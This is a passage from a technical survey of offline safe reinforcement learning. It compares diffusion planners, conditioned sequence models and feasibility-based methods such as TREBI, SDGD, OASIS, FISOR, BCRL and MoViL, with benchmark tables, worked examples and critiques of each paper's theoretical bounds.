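RCDT, the method from *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keeps CDT's inputs but changes its training. It gives more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost, and adds a reward critic that favours valuable actions and a cost critic whose predictions act as a penalty. The penalty's weight adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier against a reference cost, but that reference was 10 in every experiment, whatever budget the operator later requested, so the penalty doesn't enforce the requested budget. At the junction, two of the changes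 conflict, because the cost critic penalizes the risky route while the weighting favours lucky episodes that took it.

On three tasks with speed limits, removing the cost penalty raised RCDT's cost, in one case from 0.46 to 0.82 times the budget. RCDT also performed better than CDT on some kinds of poor data. When training used only the 60% of half-cheetah trajectories with the lowest reward, CDT's cost was 1.64 times the budget and RCDT's was 0.75.

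Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic, or CCAC, which Guo and colleagues published in 2025, uses an actor-critic method instead of a sequence model and conditions it on the budget. Critics average over luck, but they bring back the risk of badly wrong estimates. (CCAC was the method with a run at about 30 times the budget in the O3SRL experiments.)

### Results across budgets

CAPS and RCDT were each compared with CDT on the shared benchmark, using its three budgets per task.

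| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, run by Chemingui and colleagues | 0.54 / 1.66 | 0.67 / 1.09 | 0.35 / 0.69 | 18 of 38 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 34 of 38 |
| CDT, run for the RCDT paper | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 23 of 34 |
| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 29 of 34 |

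(The CAPS paper's text gives 19 tasks for CDT, but its table shows 18.) CAPS gave up reward for safety in the first two simulators, while RCDT improved on CDT in both reward and safety. The RCDT comparison excludes the four button-pressing tasks, on which CDT's cost in the CAPS experiments was 2.7 to 3.5 times the budget.

Chemingui and colleagues also report results for individual budget levels. The first number in each row is the budget for Bullet and MetaDrive, and the second is for Safety-Gymnasium.

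| Budgets | CAPS: tasks within budget, of 38 | CDT: tasks within budget, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 25 |

CAPS met the strictest budgets on fewer than half the tasks, although its average cost over the standard budgets was within the limit on 34 tasks. CDT's results may partly reflect its reward targets. Its developers had set these by hand for each task, and Chemingui and colleagues had to interpolate or extrapolate them for some of the new budgets. An operator without a simulator would face the same difficulty, because CDT needs a reward target for every budget and the right one is hard to know without testing it.

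## 2023–2026: Diffusion models for planning, regularization and data generation

CDT and its successors predict one action at a time. A diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, can produce a whole stretch of states and actions at once. To train one, researchers mix a recorded trajectory x₀ with random noise ε,

x_k = √ᾱ_k x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε,

and teach a network to predict ε from x_k. As k rises, ᾱ_k falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x_k runs from a nearly clean trajectory to nearly pure noise. To generate a new trajectory, the program starts from noise and removes a little of it at a time. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − ᾱ_k) gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more like the data.

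### Planning within the remaining budget

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, use a diffusion model as a planner. Their method, TREBI, has a stricter aim than a limit on average cost, because every single trajectory must cost at most b. The ideal distribution of plans is

q(τ) = p_β(τ) exp(αR(τ)) / Z if C(τ) ≤ b, and 0 otherwise,

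where p_β is the distribution of recorded trajectories, α sets the preference for reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lin and colleagues prove that this is the best distribution within a KL divergence ε of the data, provided that at least a fraction e^(−ε) of recorded trajectories is within budget. If only 5% are, ε must be at least 3.

In practice, TREBI makes a new plan at every step:

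1. It starts from a noisy plan whose first state is the current one.
2. While removing the noise, it predicts the plan's reward and cost. If the cost fits the remaining budget, it nudges the plan towards more reward. If not, it also pushes towards lower cost, with a weight of 100 or 1,000.
3. It generates several plans, picks the one with the highest reward among those within budget, and executes the first action.
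4. It subtracts the cost incurred from the remaining budget.

Training never involves the budget, so an operator can change it in the middle of an episode.

The paper's guarantee says that, with high probability, a trajectory drawn from q satisfies

C(τ) ≤ b + Σ γ^t K / √N(s_t, a_t),

where N counts the records of a state-action pair and K is a constant. The extra term covers errors in the estimated cost of each pair. It does not cover the chance that the environment departs from the plan. At the junction from the previous section, with a budget of 4, q simply deletes the ten crashes. With α = 0.1, it then puts 57% of its probability on the risky route. Every trajectory in q costs 0, so the bound holds. But a robot that follows these plans crashes in 11% of episodes, and its expected cost is 5.7.

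Lin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing trajectories is equivalent to choosing a policy only in deterministic environments. Their bound on reward includes a term for the difference between the two, equal to the largest possible gap between two returns multiplied by √(Lε/2), where L is the episode length. This term is uninformative unless Lε is below 2. For 200-step episodes, ε must be below 0.01, and the condition on the data then requires 99% of recorded trajectories to be within budget.

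The simulated tests used data from unconstrained policies and set budgets at 20% to 100% of a maximum close to those policies' cost. On walking robots with speed as the cost, TREBI kept nearly every trajectory within budgets of 60% or more. On some tasks, no method met the 20% and 40% budgets, even on average. Lin and colleagues suspect that the data held too few trajectories with such low costs, and TREBI did better at low budgets on the datasets with more low-cost trajectories.

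TREBI also ran for ten days on a live advertising platform, where it placed bids for 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser set a target for return on spending, and the reward was the total the advertisers paid. Each trajectory covered one advertiser's day. TREBI missed the target in 14.7% of trajectories, which is far from meeting the constraint on every trajectory, but four other methods missed it in 18.7% to 22.9%. Payments were 7.15% higher than with BCQ-Lagrangian. The comparison somewhat favors TREBI, because BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ had to use one average budget for all advertisers.

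### Making the budget a condition and the reward a nudge

Chen and colleagues aim for the same distribution of plans but object to TREBI's second step, in which a cost predictor has to judge plans that are still full of noise. On several benchmark tasks, they found that such predictions correlated weakly and erratically with true cost. Their method, SDGD, gives the budget to the diffusion model as an input instead, and uses a gradient only for reward. The direction for removing noise is

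(1 + w) s(x_k, b) − w s(x_k) + v ∇R(x_k),

where s(x_k, b) is the score for trajectories that cost at most b, s(x_k) is the score for all trajectories, and w and v are fixed weights. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the trajectories within budget.

The reward gradient can still steer a plan towards high cost, because high reward and high cost often occur together in the data. SDGD therefore changes the rewards used to train its reward predictor. If a trajectory incurs any cost in its first few steps, which the system would execute before replanning, SDGD subtracts a penalty large enough to rank its total reward below that of every trajectory with no cost in those steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, 32-step plans and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 27.5. A proposition in the paper shows that, under certain conditions, this lowers cost relative to using the original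 rewards, but not that it keeps cost within budget. Conditioning on b also keeps the lucky trajectories at the junction, as TREBI does.

With a cost budget of 10, SDGD met the limit on 36 of 38 DSRL tasks. FISOR, a diffusion policy built on feasible states, met it on 27, and TREBI on 14 (the paper's summary row has 15). SDGD's average cost was 0.70 times the budget, and TREBI's was 1.94 times. SDGD stays safe partly by doing very little. On the four button-pressing tasks, its normalized reward was between −0.05 and 0.05.

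When Chen and colleagues instead used cost for the gradient and reward for the condition, the planner exceeded the budget on every task they tried. The weights also affect cost. In the driving simulator, the largest v led to a cost of 1.84 times the budget with w = 1 and 0.21 times with w = 8, though the other combinations they tested were all safe. SDGD makes only about two decisions per second on a workstation graphics card and TREBI about one, which is also an obstacle to using them on fast-moving machines.

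### Plans that the machine can't follow

A planner can also generate states that its planned actions would never produce. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2025) addresses this by adding a second diffusion model, which models the dynamics. The method, MPDiffuser, alternates between the planner and the dynamics model while removing noise. The dynamics model corrects the planned states to fit the planned actions, and then the planner adjusts both to suit the task. A ranker predicts the reward and cost of each finished plan and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those within the remaining cost budget, or the one with the lowest predicted cost if none fits.

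An experiment in balancing a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit shows why the correction matters for safety. The experiment varied the number of plans the ranker chose from.

| Plans to choose from | Success, planner alone | Success, MPDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 69% |
| 4 | 89% | 84% |
| 8 | 91% | 93% |
| 16 | 88% | 93% |
| 32 | 74% | 92% |
| 64 | 66% | 91% |

With the planner alone, choosing from more plans improves results at first and then worsens them. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, since the best-looking of 64 plans is often one the pendulum can't follow. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, never got above 62%. It forces the planned states inside the limit, but that doesn't help if the actions lead to other states.

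On seven DSRL tasks, MPDiffuser's average cost over budgets of 20, 40 and 80 was 0.27 to 0.94 times the budget, while CDT's exceeded the budget on three. In a simulation of a four-legged robot that had to keep its body level, the cost was 0.91 times the budget for MPDiffuser and 1.05 times for the planner alone. Balim and colleagues then ran the method on the physical robot, which walked at close to the commanded speed with zero cost. The onboard computer could generate only one plan at a time, so the robot walked without the ranker's budget check.

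The dynamics model can learn from data that the planner shouldn't imitate. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, adding 10,000 trajectories of random actions to the dynamics model's training data raised the success rate from 75% to 86%. But the two models need compatible data. When the planner learned from a dataset that included expert trajectories and the dynamics model from one without them, the hopper's return was 70, compared with 98 or 110 when both used the same dataset.

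### A fast policy with a diffusion model as its guide

Generating plans at every step is slow. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind CCAC) uses the diffusion model only during training. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a diffusion model μ(a | s) to imitate the recorded actions. It then trains a small policy network that outputs an action in a single pass, with a penalty on the KL divergence of the policy from μ. The gradient of this penalty requires only the score of μ, so training doesn't require sampling actions from μ.

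DRCORL computes two directions for changing the policy's parameters θ:

g_r = E[ (∇_a Q_r(s, a) + ω ∇_a log μ(a | s)) ∇_θ a ],

g_c = E[ (−∇_a Q_c(s, a) + ω ∇_a log μ(a | s)) ∇_θ a ].

The gradient g_r raises predicted reward, g_c lowers predicted cost, and both pull the action towards the data with strength ω. (The last term is printed with the opposite sign, which would push the policy away from the data.) DRCORL follows g_r when the estimated cost is well below the budget and g_c when it is well above. In between, it averages the two. If they point more than 90 degrees apart, it removes from each the part that opposes the other before averaging.

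For example, let g_r = (5, 0) and g_c = (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average is (2.2, 0.4), which points away from g_c, so a small step along it would make cost worse. The correction changes the two directions to (3.2, 2.4) and (0, 0.8), and a small step along their average, (1.6, 1.6), improves both reward and cost. DRCORL needs cost critics to compute g_c and to decide which rule applies. It trains several and uses the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

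On four DSRL tasks with speed limits and a cost budget of 10, DRCORL's cost ranged from 0 to 0.89 times the budget, with normalized rewards from 0.68 to 0.88. CDT exceeded the budget on all four, but Guo and colleagues ran it with default settings.

### Staying close to unsafe data

The paper's main bound on cost does not mention the budget at all:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(β) + (c_max + γA) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)².

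Here c_max is the highest cost of a step, ε limits the KL divergence between π and the behaviour policy β, and A is the largest average extra cost, in any state, of taking β's action before following π. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 even if A is zero, whereas no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The bound becomes tight only as ε approaches zero, when π becomes a copy of β and therefore exceeds the budget if β did.

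In experiments on the same four speed-limit tasks, behaviour cloning incurred constraint costs of 4 to 19 times the budget. DRCORL stayed within the budget by using its cost critics to move away from the average recorded behaviour, and the penalty only restricted how far it moved.

In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly. They prepared "tempting" datasets, in which few trajectories are safe and most earn more reward than the best safe policy could. The table gives each method's cost divided by a budget of 20. The last two columns show BCQ-Lagrangian again, trained on synthetic data from two generators.

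| Task | Cloning | BCQ-Lagrangian | With data from an autoencoder | With data from OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, corridor | 2.04 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 0.79 |
| Car, corridor | 1.50 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Drone, corridor | 3.48 | 5.19 | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| Ball, circle | 2.53 | 2.62 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| Car, circle | 3.39 | 3.25 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Drone, circle | 3.29 | 3.90 | 3.31 | 0.25 |

On the original data, BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the cost budget on every task despite its cost penalty, and it did worse than plain behavior cloning on four of them. Keeping a policy close to the data can't protect against dangerous actions that the data contain.

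### Replacing the dataset

An imbalanced dataset is a problem because common behaviours pull the policy towards them more strongly than rare ones. Suppose 95 records of a bend show a car at 100 km/h and five show it at 40 km/h. A squared-distance penalty pulls the policy towards the average, 97 km/h, whatever the budget. Giving each slow record 19 times the weight moves the average to 70 km/h, but reweighting cannot add a record of a car at 55 km/h. Yao and colleagues found that reweighting worked when the dataset covered the full range of behaviour, but not on a tempting dataset.

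Their method, OASIS, generates the missing data in four stages:

1. A diffusion model learns to produce short sequences of states, given a desired reward and cost.
2. Starting from recorded states, it generates new sequences with a cost target set by the budget and a high reward target.
3. A second network infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost of each step.
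4. BCQ-Lagrangian trains on the result as if it were an ordinary dataset.

Each stage can go wrong. The generator may join two states that no action connects, and the second network will still name an action. The cost model may label a dangerous step as harmless, most likely where the original data are thin, and the learner has no true cost to check it against. The paper's theorem bounds the amount by which the final policy exceeds the budget by

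(2c_max / (1 − γ)) × (generator error + √(ε_inv/2) + √(ε_reg/2)),

where ε_inv measures the error in the inferred actions and ε_reg the distance of the learned policy from the synthetic data. There is no term for wrong labels. The bound is also loose: with c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, an ε_inv of 0.005 alone allows an excess of 10, half the budget in the experiments.

Generated data can mislead a cost critic even if every label is correct, because the data may include only lucky outcomes. At the junction, a request for high reward and zero cost produces only trips along the risky route that ended without a crash. Each of these trips is possible, but a cost critic trained on them would predict a cost of 0 for the risky route instead of the true 10. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the generated states and actions closely match those of the best safe policy.

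OASIS was the only method that stayed within budget on all six tasks. The same learner stayed within budget on only one task when trained on data from the autoencoder, whose output was largely unaffected by the requested reward and cost. On the ball's circle task, a synthetic dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough for training. Staying within budget sometimes meant losing most of the reward. For the drone in the corridor, OASIS's reward was 0.13, compared with 0.76 for BCQ-Lagrangian trained on the original data.

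For that drone and the car on the circle, the spread across three training runs implies that at least one run went over budget. Yao and colleagues describe OASIS as robust to the number of denoising steps. The reward hardly changed with the number of steps, but the cost varied widely. With 10, 20 and 40 steps, the cost was 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 times the budget on the ball's corridor task, and 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99 times the budget on its circle task.

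## 2024–2026: From average cost to no violations

OASIS and most of the other methods so far limit average cost, which permits a rare disaster if the other episodes have low enough costs. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this unacceptable for industrial control or driving and require no violations.

The obvious way to do that is to keep the cost critic and set the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so a safe state is then one whose predicted cost is exactly 0, and a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0. Zheng and colleagues instead use a violation function h(s), which is positive in states that break the constraint and zero or negative elsewhere. From it they define

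V_h(s) = min over policies π of [ the largest h(s_t) that π meets, starting from s ].

A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. The matching hazard critic Q_h(s, a) gives the worst future violation if the agent takes action a and then follows the safest policy. Safe states can now have values well below zero, which leaves room for estimation error. The definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, and had already been used in online reinforcement learning.

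### The last point at which a cart can stop

To compute Q_h from single transitions, Zheng and colleagues use a discounted update from earlier work,

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }, with V_h(s′) = min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′).

The maximum carries the worst violation backwards in time, whereas the ordinary Bellman update would add up costs. The discount makes repeated updates converge to a value that approaches the true Q_h as γ approaches 1.

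A cart rolls towards a wall at 3 cells per step. Braking lowers its speed by 1 before it moves, so a full stop takes 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells. The cart can stop one cell short of the wall if it brakes from four cells away, but from three cells away it hits the wall whatever it does. The function h = 0.5 − d, where d is the distance to the wall, is positive only at the wall.

| State | h now | Exact V_h | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
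|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells away, speed 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.54 | −0.89 | −1.26 |
| 3 cells away, speed 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| 1 cell away, speed 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| At the wall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the cart is three cells from the wall and has not violated the constraint, but V_h is positive because a violation is now unavoidable. With γ = 0.8, the same state looks feasible because each update mixes in a share of the current h, which does not yet indicate a violation. Safety therefore requires a discount factor close to 1 here.

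### FISOR: reward where safety is possible, escape where it is not

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, first trains the hazard critic. To keep unrecorded actions out of the minimum over a′, it fits V_h(s) only to the hazards of recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error. Actions with a hazard below V_h(s) get a weight of 0.9 and those above it get 0.1, which pulls V_h(s) towards the lowest hazard among the recorded actions. FISOR trains a separate reward critic the same way, with the asymmetry reversed.

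The policy then has a different task in each kind of state. In a feasible state, it maximizes reward using only actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0. In an infeasible state, a violation is coming anyway, so it ignores reward and minimizes the violation. Both tasks include a limit on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy β, and the solution is

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) w(s, a),

with the weights

- exp(α₁A_r(s, a)) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0,
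- 0 if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0,
- exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)) if V_h(s) > 0.

Here A_r and A_h are the advantages, Q minus V, for reward and hazard. In the experiments, α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5. For example, a feasible state might have three equally common recorded actions. One has a positive hazard, and the other two are safe, with reward advantages of 0.2 and −0.3. The policy never takes the hazardous action, and it takes the safe ones 82% and 18% of the time, respectively.

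This is weighted behaviour cloning, so it needs no Lagrange multiplier, and no critic has to be updated to match a changing policy. FISOR represents the resulting policy with a diffusion model trained on single actions, with each record's denoising error multiplied by w(s, a). Zheng and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained this way samples exactly from π. At deployment FISOR draws 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

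Leaving the constraint out of the reward critic is a shortcut that can reduce reward, because A_r is then computed as if later actions will pursue reward alone. Suppose one safe turn leads to a reward of 10 that only a forbidden action can collect, and another safe turn leads to a reward of 6 that a permitted action can collect. The weights favour the first turn, and the policy may end up with neither reward.

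### Results under tight limits

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from the shared benchmark, with cost limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, well below most of the original limits. They used the limits only to score the policy, which never receives them.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (reward / cost) | Bullet (reward / cost) | MetaDrive (reward / cost) | Tasks within limit, of 26 |
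|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 8 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 13 |
| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 | 5 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |

FISOR meets the benchmark's standard on all 26 tasks, but only seven show a cost of 0.00, which is FISOR's own standard of no violations. On the harder task in which a car pushes an object, its average cost was about 9 per episode. FISOR also did worse in later tests, such as Chen and colleagues' comparison with SDGD. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists a cost of about 12.6 per episode for FISOR on an easy road with dense traffic, ten times the figure in the original paper.

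The ablations are more convincing than the ranking of methods. When Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary cost critic to find the feasible states, the car's reward in the corridor fell from 0.73 to −0.33, and the drone's cost there rose from 0.55 to 5.12 times the limit. Dropping the training for infeasible states raised the cost on the harder car navigation task from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit, so much of FISOR's safety on that task comes from learning how to recover from those states. Replacing the diffusion model with a normal distribution raised the cost on the same task to 2.82 times the limit. A normal distribution has a single peak, so if the dataset includes cars passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the peak falls between the two routes.

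### What a feasible set proves

If the dynamics are deterministic and the hazard critic Q_h is exact, a policy that starts in a feasible state and always takes actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 never violates the constraint. The proof is by induction: each such action leads to another feasible state, where some action again has Q_h ≤ 0. Feasibility of the starting state alone proves only that some safe policy exists.

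A single mistake by a learned critic can break this argument. If the critic wrongly accepts the cart's state three cells from the wall, the cart may enter that state at full speed after passing every check, and no later check can prevent a crash. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the critic checks actions in recorded states, so the argument carries over to deployment only if the data cover the states that the new policy visits.

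The benchmark records only whether a step had a cost, not the distance to danger, so FISOR sets h to −1 in states without cost and to M = 25 in the others. A near miss therefore has the same h as an empty road. The value drops from about 24.5 when the cart is three cells from the wall to −1 when it is four cells away, and it is hard for a smooth network to place that drop correctly.

The value of M also affects which states FISOR treats as feasible. Take a state in which some recorded actions lead straight to a violation and the rest lead to lasting safety. With γ = 0.99, their hazards are 24.74 and −1. Because the loss weights errors asymmetrically, V_h(s) is at most 0 only if at least 73% of the recorded actions are safe. If half of the drivers in the data braked in time, FISOR would classify the state as infeasible. The policy would still learn to brake there, because in infeasible states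 low-hazard actions get much larger weights. But it would avoid every route that leads to the state, and lose reward without becoming safer. With M = 1, the required share of safe actions falls to 10%.

Random dynamics have the opposite effect. The hazard critic learns by regression, so it averages over outcomes, although V_h is defined by the worst one. An action that leads to a violation with probability q has a predicted hazard of 24.74q − (1 − q), which is negative for any q below 3.9%. A driver who takes a 3% risk at every junction therefore passes every check. With M = 1, the tolerated risk rises to about 50%, enough to admit the risky route with its 20% chance of a crash. M thus sets a hidden risk limit, and lowering it to recognize rare escapes also admits more dangerous actions. Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 because performance was best when the average predicted value was near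 zero, a criterion unrelated to the risk an operator would accept. They do list disturbances and probabilistic constraints as hard cases for FISOR.

No setting of M helps if the escape manoeuvre is missing from the data. Suppose that every recorded cart kept rolling at four cells from the wall. A learner restricted to recorded actions must then classify that state as infeasible, although braking would save the cart, and cloning has no braking to imitate. With deterministic dynamics and perfect learning, every state classified as feasible is feasible, but a state may be classified as infeasible only because the data contain no escape from it.

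### A budget that does not refund luck

Some costs are tolerable in small amounts, and others are unavoidable, so a zero limit would rule out every policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints*, from March 2026, extends feasible sets to nonzero cost budgets. Its method, BCRL, learns the lowest achievable future cost, Q_c(s, a), with an ordinary offline algorithm that ignores reward. An action is permissible if Q_c(s, a) ≤ b, where b is a running budget included in the state.

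The difficulty lies in updating b. Subtracting the cost just incurred works when the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. With chance involved, it lets a lucky robot gamble again, as CAPS did at three junctions in a row. BCRL uses a different update,

b′ = V_c(s′) + (b − Q_c(s, a)) / γ,

where V_c(s′) is the lowest achievable cost from the next state. At the first of those junctions, the budget is 10 and the risky route has Q_c = 10. Leaving discounting aside, the new budget is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 whether or not the robot crashed. The robot has paid for the risk itself, so it must take the cautious route at the other two junctions, and the expected cost is 10, compared with 24.4 for CAPS.

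The general proof uses the same accounting. The surplus is b − V_c(s), the budget minus the lowest achievable expected cost from state s. Each action uses up Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s) of the surplus, and the update carries the rest forward. The policy's expected cost is the lowest achievable cost plus the expected discounted sum of the surplus used. That sum can't exceed the initial surplus, so the expected cost can't exceed the starting budget. Harder starting states get larger budgets, but the average starting budget equals the operator's limit.

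This theorem limits only expected cost, and the robot at the junctions still crashes in one episode out of five. The theorem also needs the exact Q_c, while BCRL learns an approximation. To train the policy, BCRL attaches random budgets to recorded transitions, never below the predicted cost of the recorded action, and then clones those actions with weights based on reward. Its reward critic trains only on these transitions, which fixes FISOR's shortcut. The final policy imitates data in which Q_c(s, a) ≤ b holds, but nothing in the policy enforces that inequality.

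In a grid world with known dynamics, BCRL matched the best constrained policy when moves were deterministic and fell slightly short of it when they were random. On the shared benchmark with three budgets per task, its average reward was 0.38 at a cost of 0.57 times the budget in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.58 at 0.67 in Bullet and 0.69 at 0.81 in MetaDrive. In the same comparison, CAPS had about the same reward as BCRL in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet but only 0.38 in MetaDrive. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 times the budget, but the standard deviation was 2.10, so some results must have been several times over budget.

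### When the data contain no accidents

A hazard critic can learn where violations occur only if its training data contain some. The most dangerous settings provide the fewest examples, since an operator will stop a robot before it hits anything. The recorded trajectories then end in states that are still safe but already infeasible, like the cart three cells from the wall. Because every recorded h is −1, the critic would classify every state as feasible.

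Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, make up for the missing accidents with written knowledge. Their method, PROCO, published in May, has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule and writes a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the rule.
2. The program checks this function on recorded data. It must flag every known unsafe transition, if there are any (the method assumes at most 100), and the share of safe data that it flags must lie in a chosen range. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and tries again.
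3. A set of dynamics models, trained on the recorded data, simulates short continuations from recorded states, with noise added to the policy's actions. PROCO keeps only the continuations that end in a violation.
4. The hazard critic trains on both kinds of data. For simulated steps it uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts.

The extra strictness in step 1 has a technical purpose. Xue and colleagues prove that the learned hazard of an infeasible state is at least

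(1 − γ^t)h_min + γ^t E[h] − γ^t tKδ,

where t is the number of steps to the violation, E[h] the expected value of h at that point, δ the models' error per step, and K how strongly h reacts to errors in the predicted states. With γ = 0.99, h between −1 and 1, a certain violation and Kδ = 0.15, the bound is 0.50 for t = 3 and −0.55 for t = 10. Only the first identifies the state as infeasible. Marking a margin around each obstacle as unsafe brings the simulated violation closer and shortens t. (The printed theorem measures δ by KL divergence. The argument appears to need total variation distance, which is larger when errors are small.)

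The simulation is the least reliable part of the method. The models learn from safe data but must predict what happens just outside it, where they have no examples. A stronger version of the theorem assumes that at least one model is right about every state and action, which Xue and colleagues concede is rarely true. The method also misses hazards that the written description omits, especially when there are no unsafe transitions to test the cost function on. Li and colleagues' approach needs no description because it treats anything outside the data as dangerous, but this means it forbids every unrecorded manoeuvre, even harmless ones.

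Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to several offline algorithms improved safety by over 400% on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with few or no recorded violations. A cost can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure is presumably a ratio of costs. A large gap is unsurprising because the methods compared with PROCO had no information about danger.

### Removing doomed states layer by layer

Discounting caused the cart's misclassification at γ = 0.8, and even at 0.99 a long enough delay before the violation hides it. With FISOR's values for h, an infeasible state looks feasible once the violation is more than 324 steps away. *Monotone Viability Learning*, one of two responses from November 2026, does without discounting. Its method, MoViL, starts with the set K₀ of all states that do not violate the constraint and shrinks it:

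K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads with certainty to K_k.

For the cart, the first round removes the state one cell from the wall at speed 2. The second removes the state three cells away, because its only move that avoids the wall leads to the state just removed. The state four cells away remains after every round. *Monotone Viability Learning* proves that under mild conditions the sets shrink to exactly the states from which an agent can stay safe forever.

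MoViL learns each set with a classifier. A recorded transition counts as a positive example if it caused no violation and ended in the previous set, so the labels are always 0 or 1, however far ahead the method looks. A state remains in the set if at least 10% of the recorded behaviour there is positive. A state removed by mistake is never restored, and its removal can cause earlier states to be wrongly removed too, so MoViL also keeps any recorded state that was followed by k safe steps.

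A second theorem gives conditions under which the learned sets contain only feasible states and keep those that the data support. In each state that should be kept, the behaviour policy's probability of staying in the set must exceed the threshold by more than the classifier's error. If the classifier can err by 5 percentage points and the threshold is 10%, that probability must be more than 15%, far less than the 73% that FISOR's settings require. The theorem holds only for deterministic transitions. If transitions are random and every action in a state has an 80% chance of causing a crash, about 20% of the records from that state still look safe, so the state passes the 10% threshold because of lucky outcomes.

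The paper compares the learned sets with a numerical solution for a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle at constant speed. FVI, the third method, requires a known model of the car's dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

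MoViL is the most accurate overall, but some of its errors are on the dangerous side, where FISOR made none. When the limit is zero violations, the first column matters more than the total.

At deployment, MoViL runs a simple policy cloned from the best fifth of the trajectories whose cost is at most 10. Before each step, another classifier estimates the chance that the proposed action causes no violation and leads into the set. If the estimate is below 0.99, MoViL compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, which may also be unsafe. The 0.99 threshold applies to a single step. If every step carried a 1% risk of leaving the set, an agent would stay inside for 200 steps only 13% of the time.

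The policy stayed within the cost limit of 10 on all 17 tasks, with average costs of 4% of the limit in Bullet and 3% in MetaDrive. It also earned more reward than FISOR, averaging 0.56 against 0.43 in Bullet and 0.58 against 0.40 in MetaDrive. Its costs were the lowest in the comparison, but the aim was zero, and only five tasks had a reported cost of 0.00. The tests did not include Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR had its highest costs, on navigation tasks.

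### How often the hazard critic is wrong

The other method from November 2026, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's hazard critic, including M = 25, and changes how the policy learns from it. Exponential weights magnify errors. With α₁ = 3, overestimating an advantage by 1 multiplies a record's weight by 20. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proves that the variance of such updates grows exponentially with the variance of the critic's error, while a bound on FOCAL's grows only linearly. FOCAL trains an autoencoder to reproduce each recorded action a as â, with a push from one critic at a time:

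- in feasible states it minimizes ‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â),
- in infeasible states it minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â).

FOCAL excludes recorded actions that look unsafe in feasible states from policy training. At deployment, it generates 16 actions from random codes and takes the one with the highest predicted reward among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If none qualifies, it takes the least hazardous action. The codes vary less as V_h(s) approaches zero, so the policy becomes more conventional near danger. On a car navigation task, varying the spread this way brought the cost to 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 times with a fixed spread.

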